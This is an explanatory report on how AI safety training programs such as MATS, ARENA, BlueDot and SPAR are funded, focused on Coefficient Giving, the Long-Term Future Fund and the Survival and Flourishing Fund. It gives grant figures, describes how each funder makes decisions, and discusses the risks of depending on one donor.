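# Who funds AI safety training programs: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

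## The training programs and the funders that pay for them

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Many people in the field entered it through a training program, which may be a course, a bootcamp or a mentored fellowship. Independent organizations usually run these programs, rather than universities.

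Participants in AI safety training programs pay little or nothing. Most of the money comes from a few philanthropic funders. The largest by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made mostly small grants from 2017 until it closed in 2026.

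### Four kinds of program

Introductory courses require less of participants than other training programs do. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that started in 2022, runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Participants read for two or three hours a week, then meet for two hours in a group of about eight with a facilitator who knows the subject. Most of the courses take 25 or 30 hours, spread over either five weeks or five days. BlueDot says it has trained more than 5,000 people.

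ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London that lasts four or five weeks. It takes about 30 people who can already program and teaches them the machine-learning engineering that safety research needs. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.) The autumn 2026 syllabus began with building and training a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It then covered reinforcement learning and methods for testing what a model can do, and ended with a week-long research project.

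MATS is a 12-week mentored research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Candidates apply to work with particular mentors, much as they would for a doctoral program. Fellows spend 40 hours a week on a research project, including at least an hour with their mentor. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can stay for another six or twelve months. In recent cohorts, about 80% of those who applied to stay were accepted.

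SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time program that suits people who are keeping a job or finishing a degree. It pairs them with a mentor for three months of remote work at 5 to 20 hours a week. When announcing its new funding, Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

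People in the field describe a talent pipeline that runs from a first course to a fellowship to a job, and ARENA advertises that some of its alumni went on to MATS. But the order is loose, since MATS requires no prior experience in AI safety and SPAR accepts both undergraduates and mid-career professionals.

### What the money buys

None of the four programs advertises a fee. ARENA pays no stipend, but it covers travel, visas, housing and food so that lack of money does not keep anyone out. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, MATS pays its fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, and provides travel, housing, office space and two meals a day on weekdays. SPAR mentions no stipend for its mentees but offers a few prizes for good work. Stipends are common in the full-time fellowships. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists £15,000 for 13 weeks at LASR Labs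 in London and $8,400 a month for five months at the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley.

Computing is the cost outsiders are most likely to miss. Experiments on large models need rented chips or paid access to a company's model. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for this, two and a half times their stipend, and fellows on the non-technical tracks up to $8,000. A technical fellow who used the full allowance would cost more than $60,000 in stipend and computing over the 12 weeks, not including housing or office space. SPAR doesn't need housing or office space, but each of its projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and similar expenses, and the spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects.

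Staff are another cost. MATS employs research managers who meet most fellows and mentors every week, ARENA pays teaching assistants, and BlueDot promised to pay facilitators for about five hours of work a week, according to *Why facilitate?* on its older course site, AI Safety Fundamentals. Kairos shows that a program can do a lot with few employees but eventually needs more. It had three people in January 2026, when it was already running both SPAR and a support scheme for university groups, and it had deliberately picked programs that cost little per extra participant. It has since grown to 12 people and wants 18 by the end of the year. It also plans to stop holding down SPAR's computing costs and to hire research managers for it. Its generalist jobs start at $105,000 a year and its senior ones at $140,000, with higher pay in the San Francisco Bay Area.

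These programs depend on grants because neither employers nor trainees pay for them. A university can charge tuition, and a company that trains its own staff benefits from their work, but these programs train people for other organizations. ARENA's alumni have gone to Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behavior, and to the British government's AI Security Institute, and none of those employers has to pay ARENA for the training. The programs could charge trainees, but someone doing research for 40 hours a week needs an income, and a fee would probably deter the career-changers the programs most want to attract. A program that loses its donors therefore has no customer income to replace their grants.

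### The vocabulary of grants

A *field-building grant* is meant to increase the number or ability of people and organizations in a field, rather than to fund one piece of research. Coefficient Giving calls this "capacity building" and includes in it training and mentorship programs, events, student groups, shared offices, media and career advice. Open Philanthropy put its grants to ARENA in this category, including one of £845,790 in January 2025, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. A funder's total for field-building therefore includes more than its spending on training.

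*General support* is money that the recipient may spend on any of its work. Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field. Recipients like such grants because they can plan and hire without asking the funder's permission. But BlueDot also teaches biosecurity and now makes its own grants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $25.6 million pays for AI safety courses.

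Many new projects have no charity of their own to receive a grant. They can use a *fiscal sponsor*, an established charity that receives the money for them, keeps the accounts and answers to the tax authorities, usually for a percentage of the grant. A larger charity can also host a fund, as the Centre for Effective Altruism does with the *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund. A list of grants may therefore name the sponsor or host instead of the project.

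A funder that pays for a program judges the organizers and lets them choose the participants, while a funder that pays trainees directly has to judge each one itself. Grants to individual trainees are usually called career transition funding, and an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave graduate school, internships and independent study as typical uses. Coefficient Giving ran such a scheme until September 2026, then handed it to BlueDot along with a grant to support it.

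BlueDot now makes two main kinds of grant to individuals. By November 1, 2026, it had made 95 career transition grants worth $5.65 million, or about $59,000 each, and 1,181 "rapid grants" worth $3.5 million, or about $3,000 each. BlueDot therefore receives grants, teaches and funds individuals. The line between funding programs and funding individuals can also blur within a fellowship. MATS arranges funding for fellows who stay on for its extension, so they don't need to seek individual grants.

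### How much the funders give

Manifund, one of the smaller funders, compiles the bulletin. Its figures as of November 1, 2026 are the most complete available, but they cover all AI safety work, not just training.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
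| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| SFF | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact (its own grants) | close to $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 72% of the first column and 54% of the second. The field may be becoming less dependent on one funder, but some of the other 2026 figures are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes defenses against biological and cyber attacks. By November it had not published a list of those grants. Longview's $200 million was a target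 on a hiring page that has since been taken down. Coefficient Giving's figure is firmer. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone.

Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, and got $409 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving's own figure for that year is $351 million in commitments for technical safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024. The two totals cover different sets of grants, and the public lists omit some grants, so neither is simply a correction of the other.

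SFF's $64 million comes from a round whose recommendations are already public, and three smaller rounds are still to be decided. The fund had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in that round. The total was higher partly because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor and is paying for $29 million of it. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI's share of SFF's funding at 86% for 2025, with another 7% for biosecurity.

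The LTFF, at the bottom of the table, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its parent organization, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The $4 million in the table is Manifund's estimate for both funds combined.

The remaining funders work in quite different ways, and only some of them are plausible sources of money for a training program:

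- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays mainly for academic research. Its $10 million in 2025 went to 27 research projects.
- Manifund lets anyone post a proposal in public and gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who decide alone. Four of them put $115,000 into keeping Apart Research going, an organization that turns technical people into published safety researchers, as Manifund records.
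- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, finds most of its grantees itself and does not answer most proposals.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and supports AI safety capacity in Asia and Europe, including the Singapore AI Safety Hub.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund fills urgent gaps and has no open application.
- Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, runs grant rounds modeled on SFF's.
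- The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, which the investor Jan Beckers finances, backs individuals at any stage of their career as well as young organizations.

The table counts some money twice. If Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot grants part of that money to a career-changer, that part appears in both rows. The LTFF sent about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants on Manifund's platform. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture, and the cases it names support this. Even if all the money BlueDot gives away came from Coefficient Giving, these overlaps would total less than $20 million in 2026, compared with a column total of about $1.85 billion.

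The number of rows is more misleading than the double counting, because some of these funders share the same donors. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, nearly half of SFF's 2026 round and part of the first Lightcone Commons round, to which Tallinn also pledged $10 million. A training program could receive grants from three of these funders and still depend on two people.

No source gives a total for training alone. Coefficient Giving combines field-building with technical research and security in one figure, and Manifund sorts its figures by funder rather than by purpose. Individual grants give some idea of the scale. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, and BlueDot has its $25.6 million for three, together about $33 million a year. Some of that will go to student groups, new organizations and BlueDot's other work, and the sum excludes MATS and ARENA.

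## Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving is mainly an adviser. Its employees find, investigate and recommend grants, which Good Ventures or another charitable body then pays. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, has given away more than $5 billion but has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an event notice from Stanford's center on philanthropy (PACS).

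Tuna and Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving's main donor, Good Ventures, help govern the company whose staff recommend grants to them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* names four people on that company's board: Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, Alexander Berger (chief executive), and Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Its mission stayed the same, but it turned its program areas into funds that other donors can pay into. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to November. It recommended over $1 billion in total in 2025, so outside donors supplied perhaps a fifth. The two shared funds described in the announcement were for lead poisoning and economic growth,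 so its AI grants probably depend more heavily on Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance team, expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026, plus money from dozens of other funders the organization advises (Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*).

### Who decides

Most grants to training programs come from a team called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could harm people worldwide, such as engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI. Coefficient Giving's page *Ben Esche* lists Esche as interim program director. Esche is an accountant by training who was previously head of finance at the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity. Coefficient Giving's page *Eli Rose* still listed Rose, who joined in 2020, as program director in June 2026.

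Esche's team reports to George Rosenfeld, the deputy director for catastrophic risks, who also oversees the technical AI safety team. Rosenfeld works with Emily Oehlsen, the organization's president, who leads all its work on AI and biosecurity. Peter Favaloro heads technical AI safety (Coefficient Giving, *Peter Favaloro*). In the summer of 2026, Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress think tank, joined to oversee work on U.S. AI policy alongside Muehlhauser's governance team.

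A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's update on scaling up. The investigator's opinion therefore carries a lot of weight, and a program's organizers have good reason to care who investigates their grant.

### From first contact to renewal

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides the process into five stages. In the first, an investigator talks with a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. This stage is meant to keep applicants from wasting time on proposals that have little chance of being funded. Some teams skip it, especially if the applicant answered an open call or wants a renewal of about the same size.

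The investigation that follows usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though a complex or multi-year grant can take four to six months. The investigator asks what the applicant would do, what could go wrong and how the applicant would spend different amounts. If the case looks strong, the investigator sends a longer write-up to the approvers, who generally decide within a week or two. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for grants that don't need this approval.

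An approval at this point is conditional, because Coefficient Giving does not usually pay grants itself. It sends its recommendation to Good Ventures, to its own public charity, or to a charity that manages donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend gifts. That organization does its own legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone ahead, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 40 days for foreign ones.

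After payment, the investigator typically checks in with the grantee about every six months. Coefficient Giving doesn't require written reports by default, although the law sometimes does. If a grantee wants more money, Coefficient Giving investigates again near the end of the grant, focusing on what the grantee has achieved since the last investigation.

These timings probably overstate how long a grant takes in 2026, since the organization has shortened its investigations and removed some steps. In one recent case, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for his institute, which aims to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

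Two grants from the biosecurity team show how a grant that starts with staff approaching someone differs from one that starts with an application. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), the grantmaker Chris Bakerlee describes asking a contact about interesting people at a recent event. The contact suggested someone with a master's degree in a useful field. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended several months of full support so the person could leave a job and move into biosecurity.

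The other grant began with a proposal from the applicant, ERA, which runs research fellowships. ERA wanted to start a new one on the overlap between AI and biology, an area it thought was badly short of people. Bakerlee tested that assumption, asked colleagues about ERA's record, considered how the program might do harm and suggested changes to its structure. The grant took just under two months from proposal to approval.

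### Which calls a training program can answer

The main route to funding for an AI safety training program is an open call from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites proposals for projects such as courses, bootcamps, fellowships and internships. ("Transformative" AI would change civilization at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Organizations and individuals can apply at any time, and the team expects to decide most applications within three months. Past grantees include BlueDot, MATS and ML4Good, which runs bootcamps around the world. The team is still open to new programs in technical alignment, but suggests that training in other subjects, such as information security at AI companies or policy on the chips used to train AI, may be more neglected.

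A separate call covers programs and events on catastrophic risks, forecasting and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Projects focused on transformative AI belong under the AI call, according to the listing *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, so this call suits a biosecurity fellowship better than an AI bootcamp. Coefficient Giving also used to offer career development funding to individual trainees, which BlueDot now manages.

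The governance team also funded training through its own call for proposals, which it closed on January 25, 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* listed fellowships, mentorship, workshops and courses as eligible for funding. The team asked applicants for either a solid record or a compelling case that the program would reduce catastrophic risk. The first form was meant to take an hour. New grantees could usually expect $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and the team preferred to leave smaller grants to other funders.

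The team closed the call so that staff could spend more time finding gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them. This favors founders whom the staff already know or can find, and probably makes funding harder to get for an unknown organizer with a good idea for a governance course. That organizer can still apply to the capacity-building call, which explicitly covers governance.

Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that another part of the organization, which supports charitable giving and careers, had awarded about $13 million to 28 organizations in its first call for career programs. That was far more than planned, it said, because it received more and better applications than it expected. The grants were to help people into high-impact careers in general, so the $13 million isn't a measure of its AI safety funding.

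### MATS, from $195,000 to $23.6 million

MATS is the best-documented case. It started as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Open Philanthropy funded it from its early days. The table lists the awards on record, with grants for the same cohorts combined.

| Award | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | A two-month student program | $195,000 |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | $1,008,127 |
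| November 2022 | Third cohort | $3,585,268 |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | $1,240,840, plus a separate grant |
| November 2023 | Program support | $2,641,368 |
| May 2024 | Programs 6.0 and 7.0 | $5,763,638 |
| May 2025 | General support for two years | $23,648,000 |

The total is at least $38 million, almost two-thirds of it from the last award. The early money went through fiscal sponsors, mainly the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). BERI received the $195,000 recorded by Open Philanthropy and the second cohort's funding, which is reported in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2.6 million to BERI in November 2023.

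These arrangements make it easy to undercount the funding. For the third cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,538,000 to a charity called AI Safety Support, an award also listed in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support*, and another $2,047,268 to BERI. A search may turn up only the first grant, which is less than half the total. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy put $1,240,840 through AI Safety Support and mentioned a separate grant to BERI, so the apparent fall in funding in June 2023 may not be real.

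Open Philanthropy's funding again took two routes in 2024. *AI Safety Support* records $2,381,609, and *MATS Research MATS Program* records $3,382,029 paid to MATS itself, which had by then become an independent charity.

The $23,648,000 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, a database copy of the grant record that carries a warning that it failed a source check. The amount is still very likely right, because MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving on July 23, 2025. That is $20 short of half the grant, as one would expect from a two-year grant paid in two installments, perhaps minus a bank fee.

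Until 2024, MATS received new funding roughly every six months, usually for a particular cohort. The last award gives it two years of general support.

MATS now also trains people for its funder. Members of Coefficient Giving's technical safety team mentor MATS fellows who work as junior grantmakers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, these fellows help lead grant investigations and may draft parts of future calls. The arrangement helps Coefficient Giving, which says it is short of grantmakers, but also gives it a direct interest in the program's success. A different team, capacity building, funded the 2025 grant, though both teams report to Rosenfeld.

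### The other programs

ARENA operates on a much smaller scale. Its January 2025 grant was about $1.04 million and followed one in July 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. BlueDot's three-year grant is about $8.5 million a year. Kairos has $25 million a year for SPAR and its other work, and its 2026 grant is the largest of these in total and per year.

MATS's two-year grant averages $11.8 million a year. In 2025, MATS also reported three smaller payments from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, totaling $8.2 million.

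Much smaller sums go to local groups. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant list includes $1,647,005 for the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center, and $77,000 for AI Safety Argentina. Both grants came from the capacity-building budget.

Eli Rose evaluated AI Safety Camp, which organizes research projects for newcomers, and Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the camp's politics had ruled out funding, Rose replied that its leaders' involvement in protests against AI had not been a factor.

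### Why the funder pays for training

Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety lacks people more than money, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also expects new donors, perhaps with a great deal of money, and wants there to be organizations that can use it well. Since hiring and planning take time, it thinks a dollar today is worth more to these organizations than a dollar in two years.

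The capacity-building team calls its work "extremely leveraged" in Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from May 2026, and credits its earlier grants with much of what the whole catastrophic-risks division has achieved. The idea is that if a few months of training bring someone into the field for ten years, the funder has helped to produce ten years of work, most of which somebody else will pay for.

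Some of that work might have happened anyway, because someone who gets into a selective fellowship may well have found a way into AI safety without it. The leverage argument depends on how many fellows would not have, and the advertisement gives no estimate. Organizations can also be expected to speak well of their own work in a job advertisement.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that progress toward goals like reducing the chance of a catastrophe is hard to measure. For these goals, it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less useful, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and rankings. This is a reasonable way to choose between two fellowships, but it gives outsiders little to check.

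In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people in effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The survey can't show whether BlueDot or MATS works, because it predates BlueDot and the first MATS grant in the table. The repeated MATS renewals are better evidence, since investigators looked at the program's progress each time and kept recommending more funding. Still, the renewals show that the funder was satisfied, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between fellows and similar people who did not take part.

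### Depending on one donor

MATS received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, and about $20 million of it, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. Its other donors gave about $880,000 in total. That would cover the current $19,200 stipend for around 45 fellows in one cohort, with nothing left for housing, computing or staff.

The money came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving routinely recommends grants through all three, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, so the donor list could make the funding look more diversified than it is.

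It is also unclear whether the dependence is new. Coefficient Giving supplied only about 65% of MATS's reported cash in 2024, but another 24% came from BERI, which had been receiving Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS. At least some of that 24% was probably Open Philanthropy's money too. The $2.4 million that went to AI Safety Support for MATS that year doesn't appear in MATS's accounts.

A program that relies on Coefficient Giving could lose its funding if Tuna and Moskovitz changed their minds about AI safety, or if the staff changed theirs about the program. Neither would need to break a promise, since they could decline to renew the grant. An organizer who can raise money from only one funder will also be tempted to design the program that funder wants, even where the organizer knows the trainees better.

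But it is hard to see who else could have paid for growth this fast. SFF gave MATS $289,000 in 2025, a little over 1% of the program's cash. A program that refused to depend on Coefficient Giving would have had to stay small, and the people it would otherwise have trained would have lost out. Muehlhauser acknowledges from the funder's side that some good grantees have budget gaps partly because they are seeking other donors, whose money is scarcer.

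Coefficient Giving is trying to bring in more of those donors. Jason Schukraft leads its effort to diversify the funding of its catastrophic-risk grantees, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Jason Schukraft*. The organization also hired Joe Huston in 2026 to run its partnerships team, which had ten people when the new name was announced. Wealthy donors can pay into a shared fund or pick grants from a menu that the organization's staff prepare. The governance call, now closed, let applicants share their proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists.

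This would protect a program if Good Ventures ran short of money or lost interest. It would help less if Coefficient Giving's staff lost confidence in the program, because many of the new donors would be relying on the same staff's advice. To guard against that, a program needs funders who do their own investigations.

According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, when the farm animal welfare team stops funding a grantee, it often makes an exit grant of one more year's money at the same level, though it doesn't guarantee one. The general guide to grantmaking doesn't mention exit grants, so a training program would be unwise to budget for one.

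## The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The LTFF and SFF have each used their own evaluators, so either could fund a program or trainee that Coefficient Giving's staff had turned down. The LTFF mostly made small grants, many of them to individuals. SFF makes larger grants, and individuals need a fiscal sponsor to receive one.

### How the LTFF judged applications

Anyone could apply to the LTFF through an open form, and each application went to one of about five fund managers, most of whom had other jobs. According to informal notes on AI safety funders, signed by Austin and others, most managers volunteered about 10 hours a month, and applicants typically waited two to six weeks for an answer.

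The manager who took an application also chose how to evaluate it. In the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a team member guessed that managers made explicit cost-effectiveness calculations for only 5–20% of grants. The same manager often handled similar applications, so one calculation could inform several decisions. For other grants, the fund relied on the manager's knowledge of the field.

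In 2019 the fund's managers chose grants in rounds, combining independent votes with discussion, as they explained in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). They sent their choices to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which checked that each grant was legal and practical. The manager who was most excited about a grant usually wrote the public explanation. By July 2021 the fund accepted applications at any time, which helps a trainee who has to decide within weeks whether to take another job.

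Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF in its busiest years, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, succeeded her. The other managers included Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the web forum LessWrong, and Linchuan Zhang, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she was chair, according to the team's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023). This made the LTFF less independent of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, than its separate name suggests, although Bergal was only one of several decision-makers.

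Part-time managers had trouble keeping up as the fund grew. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Bergal counts 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, while annual grants rose from about $1.3 million to $9.1 million. The managers later advertised for a full-time chair in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, where they admitted that the part-time arrangement made the fund less reliable and left little time for feedback to applicants.

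### What the LTFF paid for

From 2017 to 2026, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Much of this came in a short period. The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million, around 40% of all the grants the fund has made.

In January 2024 the LTFF gave Aengus Lynch, a trainee, $52,000 (about $8,700 a month) for a six-month extension of the fifth MATS program, according to Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension*. Lynch planned to work on two subjects, including latent adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by disturbing its internal activity during training.

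Open Philanthropy was already funding MATS, but a grant to a program doesn't necessarily cover a fellow who wants to continue afterwards. The LTFF could evaluate that fellow and their project individually. MATS now arranges this follow-on funding itself.

Open Philanthropy also funded individuals through its own career development scheme, but the LTFF would pay people to do independent research without the support of a program or employer. Its managers described fictionalized versions of typical borderline cases in *The grant decision boundary*, including a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent work on detecting deception in AI systems. A large funder can't easily spend weeks investigating a request like that, and SFF's rules exclude it unless the researcher finds a charity to host the project.

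### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF closed because its managers wanted to stop, and Parikh gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The fund still had about $3.7 million in August 2026, roughly three times what it had given away in 2025.

Parikh thought the fund had become less necessary. Few others made AI safety grants when it started, but several funders now make many grants for research, career changes and field-building. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for example, had just started a grant platform called Lightcone Commons.

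Another reason was that CEA housed the LTFF and carried the legal risk of its grants. Some of the grants Parikh liked best were awkward for a charity to make, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy, and Parikh had begun to avoid ideas that would be hard for CEA to handle. Parikh called this a reasonable trade for CEA but no longer wanted to make it personally.

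Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking was the answer. Parikh thinks hours of evaluation matter less than the ability to notice important ideas others have missed, and that people develop this ability by running organizations or doing research. The LTFF had relied on part-time managers partly for this reason. Muehlhauser, at Coefficient Giving, thinks AI safety badly lacks grantmakers.

This is a fair argument for listening closely to researchers, but it is less convincing for small grants to trainees. Someone deciding whether to leave a job needs a prompt answer more than an original theory of AI risk. Parikh concedes that small grants especially benefit from dedicated staff.

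The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining balance, or $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects. Most of it was to go through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which CEA also houses. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors to the Transformative AI Fund, but Parikh did not want the new fund to use the old name, because the LTFF's reputation belonged to the people who had made its decisions.

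Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the Transformative AI Fund full-time. Individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with a new project can apply at any time. Grants will typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, and Lundin does not expect to make any above about $1 million for now. The fund covers AI safety, governance and supporting work such as field-building. One reason it gives for making small early grants is that the field has too few organizations.

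These terms would suit a new bootcamp or a trainee with a research plan. But the starting money would pay for only about 17 grants the size of Lynch's, so the fund needs other donors to replace the LTFF. Lundin's team promised to report every quarter on what it funds and why, starting before the end of 2026. It also said response times will be slower at first.

### How SFF turns opinions into grants

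SFF doesn't ask its evaluators to agree. In its S-process, each evaluator, or Recommender, makes separate estimates, and the donor, or Funder, decides how much to trust each of them. A round takes about six to eight months:

1. An organization applies, and its application automatically requests a Speculation Grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who decide on these requests. An approved grant usually arrives within a month and guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.
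2. The Recommenders look through the applications and investigate some of them. They estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for an applicant. This estimate is called a marginal utility function, and it usually falls as the applicant gets more money, because the most urgent needs come first.
3. The Recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
4. The Funder makes similar estimates for the Recommenders themselves, setting how valuable it is to let each one direct another dollar.
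5. An algorithm hands out the budget in small steps. At each step, one Recommender's share goes to whichever applicant that Recommender thinks would use the next dollar best, taking into account what the applicant has already received.
6. The Funder looks at the result and can change the final amounts.

Suppose a bootcamp and a fellowship apply to a round with $60,000 to give away in steps of $10,000. The Recommenders, Nadia and Tom, score each step as follows.

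| Recommender and applicant | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, bootcamp | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Nadia, fellowship | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom, bootcamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom, fellowship | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

If the Funder trusts them equally, they take turns. Nadia gives the first $10,000 to the bootcamp, which she scores at 10. Tom gives the next $10,000 to the fellowship, which he scores at 9. They continue until each has had three turns, and both applicants end up with $30,000. Tom thinks the bootcamp is worthless, but he can't stop Nadia from funding it.

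Now suppose the Funder doubles Nadia's weight, so she gets two turns for each of Tom's. She directs four steps and he directs two. Her fourth step still goes to the bootcamp, because she scores its fourth $10,000 at 4 and the fellowship's second at 2. The bootcamp gets $40,000 and the fellowship gets $20,000, although neither Recommender has changed any scores.

The process also favors applicants that one Recommender rates highly over those that every Recommender rates moderately well. If the two Recommenders were weighted equally again and both scored a third applicant's first $10,000 at 4, that applicant would get nothing, because each Recommender would always have something they liked better. If the Funder had averaged the scores instead, that applicant's first $10,000 would have beaten the third $10,000 for either of the others, which averages 3.

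The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). One company in that round, Ovelle Bio, was recommended for $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders publicly disowned the choice. In 2025 SFF added a simulated Recommender that used the Recommenders' average estimates, but this simulated Recommender directed only $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

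### Three training programs in the 2025 round

Twelve Recommenders took part in the 2025 round and recommended $34.33 million, all of it from Tallinn. Six worked on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track about sharing the benefits of AI, and three on a Freedom Track about preventing concentrations of power. Recommenders could fund applications outside their own track, and many did.

| Program | From the Main Track | From the Freedom Track | Total | Part that is a matching pledge |
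|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $289,000 | $0 |
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $110,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from fields such as biology and physics into AI safety. It got three and a half times as much as MATS in this round, almost all of it from three people. The whole grant to AI Safety Camp, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, came from the same three people.

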